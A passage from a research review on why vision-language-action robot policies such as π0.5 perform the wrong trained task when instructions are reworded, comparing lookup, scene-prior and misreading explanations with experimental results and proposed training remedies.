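In 264 runs (69%), the robot's behaviour resembled something from its training. It performed the original task in 200, another trained task in 59, and a mixture in 5. In 101 runs (27%), it did what the change required, or nearly so. Only 16 runs (4%) were incoherent. A second annotator labelled 117 videos and agreed in 91% of cases on whether the behaviour was familiar. On the same probes, GR00T N1.7 showed familiar behaviour slightly more often (73%) and was also incoherent more often (13%).

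The LIBERO-Goal runs are the most informative. This table leaves out three runs with a shortened instruction. The agent performed the original task in all three.

| What changed in the instruction | Runs | Original task | Another trained task | Request followed | Incoherent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| The destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
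| Two or more of these | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |

All ten tasks share this kitchen, so even when the robot performed the original task, it must have identified that task from the words that stayed the same. The robot switched to another trained task more often when more of the sentence changed, from 2 of 33 runs with a new verb to 21 of 30 with several changes at once. A rule that picks the trained task with the closest wording would produce roughly this pattern, but a policy that ignored the instruction would not.

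In the LIBERO-Object probes, the researchers kept the instruction the same and moved the objects. When they shifted the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 runs. When they swapped the target with another object and also shifted the other object by 10 cm, the arm went for the wrong object in all nine runs and tracked it smoothly to its new position. The arm was therefore using its cameras to guide its movement, even towards the wrong object, rather than replaying fixed coordinates.

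The probes are seriously limited as evidence about phrasing because most of them changed the request. By the paper's descriptions, 69 kept the instruction, 60 changed the description of the bowl's location and moved the bowl to match, and the other 252 changed the verb, the object, the destination or more. If the request is to put the plate on the cabinet, no trained instruction is correct, so a lookup has to go wrong. "Set the merlot on top of the cabinet" does have a correct trained instruction, which a lookup could find. The probes are therefore good evidence about what π0.5 does when no trained instruction is correct, but only indirect evidence about how often it misses a correct one that exists.

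The 60 altered descriptions come closest to rewording, and π0.5 handled 47 of them correctly. But these results don't clearly distinguish understanding from lookup, because putting the bowl on the plate could satisfy both the old request and the new one.

### Reading and swapping the internal state

If the policy works by lookup, something inside it should act as the key. In π0.5, the action decoder reads stored arrays that the vision-language backbone computes from the images and the instruction. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* tests whether these arrays predict which task the robot performs.

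The researchers took 45 LIBERO-Goal runs in which a changed instruction had led the robot to perform another trained task. For each run, they computed the internal state that the changed instruction produced. Keeping the images fixed, they computed the state for each of the ten trained instructions and ranked the ten by similarity to the first state. The instruction for the task the robot had performed ranked first in 34 of the 45 runs and in the top three in 43. Random guessing would rank it first in four or five runs.

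A text-only comparison that counted shared words, giving rare words more weight, ranked the performed task first in 22 runs. Surface wording therefore predicts the substitute task fairly well, but the internal state predicts it better. This means that f in the lookup formula depends on more than word overlap.

The researchers chose these runs because each had ended in another trained task, so the result doesn't show how often the nearest internal state would have predicted a switch that never happened. The result is also only a correlation.

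To test for causation, they replaced the state while the robot was running. They listed all 50 pairs of LIBERO-Object tasks in which one task's scene also contains the other's target. At every decision, they overwrote the arrays with a copy computed from the other task's first image and instruction. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 when they left the original arrays in place. The same experiment on GR00T N1.7 redirected the arm in 121 of 200 runs.

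Inserting the state sometimes redirected the arm, but no run completed the other task with either policy. This isn't surprising, because the inserted state was frozen at one moment and the decoder no longer had a live view of the scene. The frozen state also contained the other task's image, so the words alone may not have caused the redirection. Results tended to be all or nothing. For π0.5, 25 of the 50 combinations redirected the arm in all four runs and 21 in none.

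A smaller test better isolates the effect of the words. The researchers kept the images the same, inserted the state for a different instruction at a single decision, and measured how the predicted movement changed. On a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction, the change had a similarity of 0.44 to the demonstrated movement for the inserted instruction and 0.18 to the demonstrated movements for other tasks. The instruction part of the state therefore steers the arm. A lookup requires this, but a grounded policy would also change direction when the instruction changed, so this test alone doesn't favour either model.

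### What an instruction retrieves

Moving the objects distinguishes the two models better. The arm should go to where the named object stood in training if the instruction retrieves stored movements, and to the object's current position if the policy connects the name to the object in the scene.

*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) tested this on LIBERO-Object, where the target is at the centre of the scene in five tasks and in the top-right corner in the other five. Li used "pick up the cream cheese" for every central target and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every corner target, so most instructions named the wrong object. π0 still picked up the scene's target in 94% of runs. When Li moved the targets to other positions, all four policies in the study scored zero. Their arms moved to the old location and put whatever was there in the basket.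 Li calls this spatial overfitting, meaning that the policies had learned to link "cream cheese" to whatever object was in the cream cheese's original position.

The two-instruction test is weak evidence of how OpenVLA-OFT uses words. The model scored 99%, but Fang and colleagues found that it does about as well with no instruction. π0 is a better model for studying the effect of wording, since it scored only 28% when Li left the instruction blank.

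Li also showed that the key need not be a readable sentence. For each task, Li averaged π0's internal states at the positions of the instruction's words over 20 demonstrations. Adding this average back while the instruction was blank raised success on LIBERO-Goal from 16% to 82%. Li then converted early-layer averages into the nearest vocabulary items, which gave strings of mostly meaningless symbols. With the best set of these strings as instructions, π0 completed 66% of LIBERO-Goal tasks. Many of the strings kept a real word or two, such as "wine" or "cabinet", which may account for much of this success.

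In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested six VLAs on a more precise version of the question. They kept a LIBERO-Object scene unchanged but gave the trained instruction for a different object in it. They chose cases where the gripper could go to three distinct places: where the scene's usual target was, where the requested object was, and where the requested object had been in its own demonstrations. They recorded where the gripper first closed.

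| Policy | Runs | Usual target's place | Requested object's training place | Requested object itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first three policies behaved much as the lookup model predicts. Changing the instruction changed where they went, but they still went to a remembered place. The other three mostly did what was usual in the scene, which fits the scene prior explanation instead. The lookup model therefore fits only some of the policies, even though all of them learned from the same benchmark.

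*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a result for π0.5 that is hard to reconcile with this. Here too, the instruction named a different visible object in LIBERO-Object scenes, but π0.5 still went for the scene's original target in 86.5% of trials. Part of the discrepancy may come from the suite's design. The targets occupied only two places in training, so for many requests a lookup would also send the arm to the original target, whereas Zhang and colleagues used only cases where a lookup would send it elsewhere. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because if half of the trials had been such cases and π0.5 had behaved as it did for Zhang and colleagues, it would have gone for the original target only about 60% of the time. The two groups may also have tested differently trained copies of the policy.

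### Lookup and grounding in one policy

Zhang and colleagues then showed that π0.5 partly resembles both idealised policies. The instruction reaches its action decoder by two routes. The decoder can read the words directly, or it can read the parts of the image representation that already incorporate them. The second route can link a name to an object's current position.

In one experiment, researchers swapped the requested object with another, kept the trained instruction, and blocked either the route through the image or the direct route. With both routes open, the gripper first closed on the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. The count fell to 0 when they blocked the route through the image and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the gripper closed on the right object in 199 of 200 runs.

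The lookup therefore seems to happen through the direct route, which would go unnoticed in familiar scenes because the remembered and actual places are the same. To test this route, Zhang and colleagues gave the decoder a second object's instruction while the image route still received the correct one, "orange juice". The gripper closed at the second object's training place in 16 of 50 runs. It never did so when the decoder received the original instruction or none. When they also removed the instruction from the image route, the arm went to the second object's training place in all 50 runs, although it did so in 30 runs even when the decoder received no instruction. On the alphabet soup task, the second instruction did not send the arm to its object's training place in this way, so the effect varies by task.

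They then strengthened the image route and suppressed the direct one while the policy ran, without retraining it. Success on LIBERO-Object with swapped objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. This gain is evidence against a pure lookup table, which would have no grounded signal to strengthen.

These experiments used trained sentences and moved the objects, so they provide evidence about what an instruction retrieves once the policy has recognised it. They leave open how the policy matches an unfamiliar wording to one trained instruction rather than another.

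### Rewordings that leave the key unchanged

On the lookup view, a paraphrase is harmless as long as it is closer to the right trained instruction than to any other. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports this kind of robustness. With the paraphrases from LIBERO-PRO, π0.5's success on LIBERO-Goal went from 96.4% to 94.6%, and GR00T N1.7's from 94.2% to 93.8%. The researchers first had to repair the benchmark's released code, which gave policies the original instruction instead of the paraphrase and so would have made any policy look robust to rewording.

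They also ran one of the few physical tests in this literature, using a UR5e arm. They trained π0.5 on "pick up the [object] and put it in the box" and then asked it to "pick the [object] and place it into the box". It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. The same policy succeeded in 3 of 40 when the objects and the box were in new positions. The rewording kept every noun, though, and Kim and colleagues found that renaming the object causes most of the drop in performance, so the policy might have done worse if the instruction had used a new noun such as "merlot".

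*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* examined how altered instructions affect the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The researchers ran each policy on an altered instruction, restored the internal activity from the original instruction layer by layer, and measured how much the predicted movement improved. Using synonyms or more general words had little effect. Replacing an object's name with that of something absent from the scene also had little effect, which is more troubling because that change makes the task impossible. Swapping "left" and "right" had a large effect. However, the data came from LIBERO-Long, where the policy can usually identify the task without reading the object's name.

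Stronger evidence comes from LIBERO-Goal, where Jiang and colleagues replaced object names with random nouns. π0.5 still completed the original task in 81.5% of episodes, and GR00T N1.7 in 75.2%. With a random sentence, the rates dropped to 11.7% and 4.0%. So the policies needed the sentence, but apparently not the object names. The remaining words identify five of the ten tasks outright ("turn on the ..." can only be the stove). The other five tasks form a group of three and a group of two, and within each group the remaining words are the same. A lookup that used only those words and chose one task from each group would score 70%, not far below the two VLAs. Two policies of another type, which also learn to predict video, scored 49.0% and 61.4%.

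The lookup view can fit any result, because its proponents can say that the key stayed the same when a rewording works and changed when it fails. Unless researchers measure the key separately, the view only redescribes the outcome without explaining it. They could use the internal-state ranking to find the nearest trained instruction for each of Kim and colleagues' 4,092 rewordings before the arm moves, predict the task from it, and count how often the robot performs that task, including the cases where they predict no error.

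### Training one sentence on several scenes

If the lookup persists because each training sentence always goes with the same movements, the obvious remedy is to break that link. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* proposes Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), which adds demonstrations where the same sentence requires different movements because the scene differs. A policy that uses only the sentence can't fit both demonstrations in such a pair.

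In simulation, the researchers mirrored or shifted a scene, transformed the recorded path to match, replayed it, and kept only the replays that completed the task. They also changed the training loss so that both halves of a pair (o, ℓ, a) and (o′, ℓ, a′) contribute to the same update:

L = L(o, ℓ, a) + L(o′, ℓ, a′)

| Test of π0.5 | Standard training | With added demonstrations and paired loss |
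| --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects swapped | 36% | 59% |
| LIBERO-PRO, different request | 21% | 28% |
| Real arm, new positions | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Real arm, reworded instruction | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

On the real arm, both policies were trained on 400 demonstrations, so the improvement didn't come from having more data. The standard policy's demonstrations all used a single layout, while the other's were spread over four. Most of the improvement came from the varied layouts, since training on them without the paired loss already gave 30 of 40. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the original demonstrations include the same instructions in different scenes, and the paired loss alone raised the share of runs that completed five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%.

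One failed attempt supports the reasoning behind the method. When the researchers mirrored LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back, the correct movements changed but the images looked much the same to the policy, so it couldn't tell from the instruction or the images which movements to make. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

The improvements were also limited to what the new data varied. When LIBERO-Spatial instructions named a new destination, the standard policy still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 runs, while the ECT policy did so in only 3. When the instructions named a new object, both policies still picked up the bowl. Every LIBERO-Spatial instruction mentions the same black bowl, so neither policy needed the object's name to learn that suite's tasks.

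When the researchers repeated the 381 probes with an ECT policy, familiar behaviour fell from 69% to 47% of runs, and the share in which the policy followed the change rose from 27% to 48%. This comparison is less well controlled than the others because the researchers had also fine-tuned different parts of the network in the two policies. On LIBERO-Goal, the ECT policy still reverted to familiar behaviour in 61% of runs.

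These results are good evidence that uniform demonstrations cause much of the problem with moved objects, but weaker evidence that wording acts as a lookup key. Training on several layouts should help any policy that has never seen its objects move, including one that relies on how the scene looks and hardly uses the sentence. The remedy also does not act on wording. Both demonstrations in a pair have the same sentence, so the policy learns nothing about which sentences mean the same thing. On LIBERO-PRO's paraphrases for LIBERO-Goal, success was 92.9% with standard training and 93.3% with ECT.

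Training on the same demonstrations with varied instructions worked well in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. If wording acts as a lookup key, this training helps by giving each trained task more keys. It would also help a policy that had simply misunderstood the words, by teaching it what they mean, so its success doesn't favour either explanation.

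## The view that the policy falls back on what is usual in the scene

On this view, the policy has learned what usually happens in a given arrangement of objects, and it does that unless the instruction shifts it strongly enough towards something else. An unfamiliar wording may shift it only weakly. This would explain a result that the lookup view can't: when Zhang and colleagues named a different object, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA, and usually SmolVLA, kept reaching for the scene's usual target.

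### Weighing the instruction against the scene

Fang and colleagues and Lian and colleagues both express this idea with Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) · P(ℓ | a, o)

The first factor, P(a | o), is the scene prior, the probability of action a given the observation alone. If most demonstrations in a kitchen begin with the arm reaching for the bowl, that movement has a high prior. The second factor, P(ℓ | a, o), is the likelihood, the probability of instruction ℓ given action a and the observation. "Turn on the stove" has a high likelihood when the action is reaching for the knob and a very low one when it is reaching for the bowl. Multiplying the two factors gives each action a score, and dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the action's probability.

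The rule describes how a policy would behave if it had learned the statistics of its training data and combined them correctly. A VLA doesn't calculate the two factors separately.

Suppose a policy is trained on three tasks in a kitchen, with unequal shares of the demonstrations, and the user wants the rarest task. The shares and likelihoods in this example are invented.

| Task | Training share | Likelihood of "turn on the stove" | Result | Likelihood of "turn on the hob" | Result |
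| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowl on the plate | 0.6 | 0.01 | 6% | 0.25 | 55% |
| Wine bottle on the rack | 0.3 | 0.01 | 3% | 0.25 | 27% |
| Turn on the stove (commanded) | 0.1 | 0.98 | 92% | 0.50 | 18% |

With the familiar wording, the stove scores 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, against 0.006 for the bowl and 0.003 for the bottle, so it scores highest despite being rare in training. With the unfamiliar wording, the stove scores 0.05, against 0.15 for the bowl and 0.075 for the bottle. The wording still favours the stove by two to one over each alternative, but the bowl task was six times as common in training, so the wording would have to favour the stove over the bowl by more than six to one for the stove to score higher.

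The arithmetic is correct and involves no surface key, so a policy can revert to the most frequent task by reasoning correctly from weak evidence. The example assumes that the policy gets little information from "turn on the hob". Whether it should get so little is a separate question, since most English speakers would find the phrase clear.

It also treats the choice of task as a single decision. In practice, a policy predicts a short stretch of movement, carries it out, observes the scene again and predicts the next. Once the gripper has reached the bowl, the scene looks like the middle of a bowl demonstration, and the prior might now be 0.98 for the bowl and 0.01 for each of the others. Given "turn on the hob", the policy would then have a 97% probability of continuing with the bowl. Even the trained wording would only make the stove as likely as the bowl. A slight initial preference could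 therefore lead the policy to carry out an entire substitute task.

Fang and colleagues saw something similar on a real robot arm. They trained π0.5 to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they asked for only the apple, the robot often added the banana too, as if the half-filled tray had become a stronger cue than the instruction.

### How the training loss shapes the fallback

A robot has to make one movement even when several are plausible, and its training loss affects which one it makes. Suppose the bowl is 10 cm to the left of the gripper, the bottle 10 cm to the right and the stove knob 20 cm to the right. With the probabilities from "turn on the hob", the policies would ideally behave as follows.

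| Training loss | Best prediction | First movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | The mean | About 1 cm right, towards nothing |
| Absolute error | The median | 10 cm left, to the bowl |
| Flow matching | A random sample | To the bowl 55% of the time, the bottle 27%, the knob 18% |

Squared error blends the tasks because the average of three movements can be a movement that no demonstration contained. The median matches a real task here because the bowl has more than half of the probability. If no task had more than half, the median would be whichever movement lay in the middle, even if it were the least likely of the three. A policy trained with absolute error also takes the median separately for each direction of movement, so it could combine one task's sideways motion with another task's height.

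OpenVLA-OFT is trained to minimize absolute error, yet it completes whole tasks in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen when the instruction is gibberish. One possible reason is that even a compromise movement brings the gripper closer to one object than to the others, and the scene then looks more and more like the demonstrations for that object.

π0 and π0.5 use flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement in small steps. At each step, the policy predicts a direction v and moves the unfinished action A a short way along it:

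A ← A + δv

Here δ is the step size. The predicted direction is an average over the movements that fit the unfinished action. At first that includes all three tasks. Once the unfinished action is closer to the bowl movement, the other two contribute almost nothing, and the remaining steps lead to the bowl rather than to a blend of the three. A different draw of noise can lead to the bottle. This fits the reruns by Jang and colleagues, in which the GR00T checkpoints often ended differently from the same starting state when only the noise changed.

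A policy trained with flow matching should usually carry out a whole task when the instruction is unclear, but not always the same task. This assumes that its output under an unfamiliar sentence is close to the best guess from the scene. Training doesn't guarantee that, because the loss only scores outputs for the training sentences.

### Why a network might revert to a best guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, supplied evidence that networks often do revert to something like a best guess. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions tended to move towards a constant. That constant was often close to the "optimal constant solution", the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input at all:

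f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ are the N training labels and L is the loss. For squared error, f* is the average label. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, f* is the share of each label in the training data.

They found this pattern in eight datasets, nearly all of images, with three different losses and with both convolutional networks and transformers. Their explanation has two parts:

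- Training inputs produce internal signals that line up well with the network's weights. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so their signals shrink as they pass through the later layers.
- With little signal left, the output comes mostly from the constants that the network adds regardless of the input. In the trained networks they examined, these constants together came close to the optimal constant solution.

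Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted to the constant when they blurred the images, but moved away from it when they added speckled noise, predicting higher ages for noisier images. They suggest it may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. Similarly, an unfamiliar instruction that happens to resemble the instruction for another task may give the policy a strong signal for that task. The resulting behavior would look more like lookup than reversion.

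Another of their experiments shows that the fallback depends on the training data. They trained one network to predict the reward for labelling an image or abstaining, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Abstaining is the best choice when the network can't see the image, and the network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining had never been the right answer in its training. Robot demonstrations similarly contain no examples of waiting.

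The result doesn't transfer directly to a reworded instruction, though. Kang and colleagues made the whole input unfamiliar, whereas a robot told to "turn on the hob" still has a familiar view of the kitchen. The best constant output for a robot policy would be the same movement at every moment of every task, which wouldn't complete any of them. The idea can explain why a robot competently performs a different task only if the words lose their influence and the scene doesn't, leaving the policy with its best guess from the scene, P(a | o). This is a reasonable extension of the idea, but Kang and colleagues didn't test it, and they left imitation learning for future work.

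Later research has narrowed the claim. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows that a single layer-normalisation layer, which rescales internal signals to a standard size, keeps a network's output bounded however far the input is from the training data. The outputs of standard networks can "explode". VLAs are transformers, which normally have many such layers, so exploding outputs are less of a concern for them, but a bounded output can still be far from the best guess.

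*Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats the pattern that Kang and colleagues found as an exception to the view that networks diverge on unfamiliar inputs, and limits that view to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. It also argues that reverting is in some respects more dangerous than diverging, because people are less likely to question a plausible output. For example, they may not notice the mistake when a robot neatly puts away the wrong object.

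Language models provide related evidence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) describes a finding that their answers to unfamiliar inputs drift towards a hedged default. The form of that default depends on how the fine-tuning data handled unfamiliar examples.

### New requests in familiar scenes

The most direct evidence for a scene prior in robot policies comes from LIBERO-CF, a benchmark by Fang and colleagues. It adds 50 new tasks to familiar LIBERO layouts. The robot could physically do these tasks, but there were few or no demonstrations of them in those layouts. In some tasks, the target object was only in the background during training, and in others it was absent from the fine-tuning data. Fang and colleagues ran each task 50 times and recorded whether the robot did the new task or the one it had learned in that scene.

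| Policy | New task completed | Scene's old task completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 13.8% | 39.3% |

All four policies completed the old task far more often than the requested one. Poor motor control on unfamiliar tasks could explain the low success on the requested task (first column), but not the high success on the old one (second column).

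The researchers then took 15 of these tasks and removed the object that the old task used. Average success across OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, and for π0.5 alone it rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Evidently the policies could carry out many of the requests they had been failing, and the presence of the old object had been drawing them away. A policy that retrieved the old object's remembered position would have reached for the empty spot. But removing an object also makes a scene less cluttered, which could account for some of the improvement.

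The positions where π0.5 closed its gripper are consistent with a competition between scene and instruction. They clustered tightly around the old object when the instruction was the trained one, but spread around both the old object and the requested one when the instruction was new. With no instruction, most were again near the old object.

Fang and colleagues stress that the tasks in LIBERO-CF are new, not rewordings of trained ones. This makes it a particularly severe test, because the scene prior is close to zero for a task that the policy has never seen in that layout. The instruction therefore has to influence the policy much more than it would in a kitchen where the policy has practised the commanded task.

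Their experiments with a real arm are closer to the worked example. In each scene, π0.5 received 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two others. In a scene with three identical cups, where the usual task was to pick up the middle one, the robot went to the middle cup in 15 of 20 trials when asked for the left or right one. In a scene with three drinks, where the usual one was Coke, it went to the Coke in only one of 20 trials when asked for Sprite or Fanta.

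The demonstration shares were the same in both scenes, so they can't explain the difference. On a Bayesian account, "Sprite" gave the policy much stronger evidence than "left" did. That seems likely, since π0.5 probably learned more about named objects than about positions in a row in its earlier training. But each scene had only 20 trials and the scenes differed in other ways, so the comparison is more suggestive than controlled.

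### Amplifying the instruction

If the instruction points the right way but too weakly, strengthening its effect should help. Fang and colleagues do this with Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), which compares the movement a policy predicts with the instruction, a_cond, to the movement predicted from the images alone, a_uncond:

a_CAG = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

The difference in brackets estimates the instruction's contribution. Setting ω to 1 leaves the policy unchanged, and a larger ω exaggerates that contribution. The researchers used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene.

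In terms of probabilities, the equivalent adjustment would raise the likelihood to the power ω:

P(a | o) · P(ℓ | a, o)^ω

For "turn on the hob" in the worked example, ω = 1.5 would raise the probability of the stove from 18% to 24%, but the bowl would still be more likely, at 51%. With ω = 3, the stove would be more likely than the bowl, at 47% compared with 35%.

CAG is cruder because it adjusts the movements themselves. If the image-only prediction is 10 cm to the left and the instruction changes it to 4 cm to the left, CAG with ω = 1.5 produces a movement of 1 cm to the left, which may not lead to any object. Fang and colleagues found that too large an ω made the robot's manipulation less accurate.

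The image-only prediction came either from the same policy with the instruction removed or from a separate policy trained without language. π0.5 improved on LIBERO-CF with either method.

| Version of π0.5 | Requested object touched | New task completed | Old task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| CAG, instruction removed | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| CAG, separate image-only policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

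The improvement supports the view that π0.5 extracted some useful information from the new instructions but acted on too little of it. Even the best version, though, completed the old task more often than the new one. Its success on the old task fell by 24.7 points while success on the new one rose by only 8.5, so weakening the fallback often left the robot completing neither. CAG can't amplify information that the policy never extracted from the instruction. With OpenVLA-OFT, the separate image-only policy cut completions of the old task from 78.6% to 41.0%, but success on the new one reached only 2.1%.

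As an alternative, the researchers trained π0.5 with some instructions randomly deleted, so that one policy could predict actions with and without instructions, and applied CAG to it. Success on the 15 background-object tasks fell from 24.4% for the unmodified policy to 3.7%, while completions of the old task rose from 56.9% to 86.5%. Training on examples without instructions seems to have made the policy rely even more on the scene.

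Zhang and colleagues retested CAG on three of the four groups of LIBERO-CF tasks. It again improved π0.5's success on new requests, from 12.3% to 17.9% with the version that removes the instruction and to 19.0% with the version that uses a separate policy. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, however, the version that removes the instruction lowered success from 96.7% to 87.7%.

CAG could also send the robot to the wrong place more often. When Zhang and colleagues moved the alphabet soup and put the butter where the soup used to be, π0.5 reached the soup in 21 of 50 episodes without CAG and 5 with it. In most of the others, it went for the butter. Their earlier experiments had shown that part of the instruction's effect is to pull π0.5 towards the named object's old position, and CAG amplifies that part too. The scene prior and the lookup can thus operate in the same policy, and a remedy for one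 can make the other worse.

### When the context gives the task away

An instruction adds little where the scene already predicts it, and Lian and colleagues argue that this is common because operators usually repeat one task in one scene. Writing Bayes' rule in full shows what is left:

P(a | o, ℓ) = P(a | o) · P(ℓ | a, o) / P(ℓ | o)

Knowing the action then makes the instruction no easier to predict, so P(ℓ | a, o) is about equal to P(ℓ | o). The two terms cancel, leaving only the scene prior. Lian and colleagues call this "information collapse".

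A VLA trained without instructions on demonstrations for RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark, succeeded in 44.6% of episodes across 24 tabletop tasks. The same model with instructions succeeded in 47.8%, so the instructions added very little to what it could do from the scene alone.

Another of their experiments shows that collapse is not inevitable. They trained an image-only model on two large collections of real robot demonstrations and tested it in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the training scenes. The image-only model fitted the training data reasonably well but succeeded in almost none of the tests. The same type of model trained with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of them. If ordinary training had reduced the model with instructions to its scene prior, it should have failed too.

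Their remedy, LangForce, trains a model to predict actions both with and without the instruction. It also rewards the model when its internal representation of the action makes the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does:

log P(ℓ | a, o) − log P(ℓ | o)

LangForce adds a training term that gives no reward for an action that would be equally likely under any instruction. Success in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, though 2.3 points of that gain came from a change in architecture that the method needs. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. When a real arm was asked to pick up a block of a colour missing from training, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials with LangForce and 2 of 30 with the ordinary model. These tests cover new scenes and objects, so they don't show whether the method helps with a reworded instruction.

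Similar behavior appears in agents that act only through text. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVOKE*, fine-tuned a small language model on successful runs of ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. They then built 812 pairs of goals in which both goals had the same situation, history and available actions but required different actions. The model chose correctly for both goals in only 19.5% of pairs. In more than half of its errors, it chose the action that was right for the other goal, as one would expect if the model acts on the situation and largely disregards the goal.

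This doesn't seem to happen because the policy lacks information about what its actions do. From the model's internal state before an action, Guo and colleagues could predict almost perfectly whether the action would, for example, leave an object clean or hot. They could do the same with the original language model, before any training on the game.

One training method keeps the situation fixed, changes the goal, and teaches the model to rank the same actions differently. After this training, the model chose the action that suited the other goal in only 6.4% of decisions, and its success rate in unseen games rose from 60.4% to 91.8%. The same ranking method with only the original goals reached 82.8%, or 85.9% when the number of training updates was matched, so varying the goal contributed part of the gain.

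The parallel with robots is limited because the goals in these pairs were clearly worded and the test covers single decisions, not whole substitute tasks. Still, the test shows that an agent can fall back on what is usual in a situation even when neither the wording nor its knowledge of the actions is an obvious obstacle.

### Scenes with many tasks

The main objection to the scene prior explanation comes from the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, where ten tasks share one scene. Without an instruction, the three VLAs that Fang and colleagues tested there scored between 3.4% and 10.2%. When given the trained instruction for another task, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 followed it 97% of the time. The scene evidently doesn't determine the task in this kitchen, and Kim and colleagues found their large performance drops for reworded instructions in the same kitchen.

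Xie and Alanwar tested an OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four LIBERO suites by replacing each task's instruction with one for a different task. The policy completed the newly instructed task in 98% of episodes in LIBERO-Goal, where the scene is compatible with several tasks, but in 0% in LIBERO-Object, where the layout identifies the original task. In LIBERO-Object, π0.5 completed the newly instructed task in 28% of episodes and the original task in 30%. How strongly a policy falls back on the scene therefore depends on its training as well as on the layout.

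They also tried to create a scene prior artificially. They fine-tuned a VLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each task. The square alone could identify the task, but the policy learned almost nothing from it. When the square and the instruction indicated different tasks, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task indicated by the square in only 7 to 8% of episodes.

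Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the pretrained model's existing ability to distinguish the instructions, which let it fit the data without relying on the square. This counts against the simple claim that a policy will fall back on anything in the scene that predicts the task.

Defenders of the scene prior can reply that a trained instruction gives strong enough evidence to overcome the prior, but that the prior may still decide the outcome when the words carry little information. In the worked example, the same policy with the same prior does the commanded task 92% of the time with one wording and 18% with another. The reply also fits well with the gradual decline that Xie and Alanwar saw as they removed words from the instructions, which ended in a default task when nothing readable was left.

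The low scores without instructions don't rule out a prior either, since a policy that completed its default task in every episode would still score only 10%. By the same reasoning, π0's 3.4% suggests that it completed some task in about a third of its episodes.

The reply does not explain why the errors concentrate on one task, however. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks have equal numbers of demonstrations, so a prior that matched the training shares would give each task the same probability. If the unfamiliar wording then made the commanded task twice as likely as each of the other nine, it would have a probability of 18% and each of the others 9%. The robot would often do the wrong task, but its errors would be spread evenly. Kirouane and colleagues' robot instead put the bowl on top of the cabinet in 29 of its 42 substitutions. The policy's scene prior could explain that only if it were much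 more lopsided than the training data. Researchers could measure that prior by running the policy with an empty instruction, then check whether it predicts the errors that the same policy makes with reworded instructions.

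## The view that the policy misreads the words

A robot might also do the wrong task because it misinterprets the sentence. For example, a robot told to "switch on the hot plate" might reach for the plate on the table. In the strongest version of this view, misinterpretation is the only problem, so the policy would do what the user asked if it understood the sentence.

The view separates reading from acting:

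π(a | o, ℓ) = Σₘ q(m | o, ℓ) · π(a | o, m)

Here m is a task that the instruction might mean, q is the probability of that reading, and π(a | o, m) is how the policy acts once it has a reading. This view claims that π(a | o, m) works and q is wrong, although real VLAs don't have two identifiable stages like these.

A lookup policy also gets from a sentence to a task, so the misreading view also requires that individual words have a meaning for the policy. If the policy misunderstands "dish" in one sentence, it should misunderstand "dish" in others.

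### Systematic and random misreading

This view has three versions, which lead to different predictions. The error may be systematic, with the policy always misreading certain words in the same way. It may also be random, either because the policy's reading of a phrase varies by chance from episode to episode, or because accidents of training, such as the order of the data, fix how the policy reads the phrase from then on.

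| Version | Repeated episodes with one policy | Retraining with another seed | Other sentences with the same word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systematic | Same error each time | Same words fail | The word fails there too |
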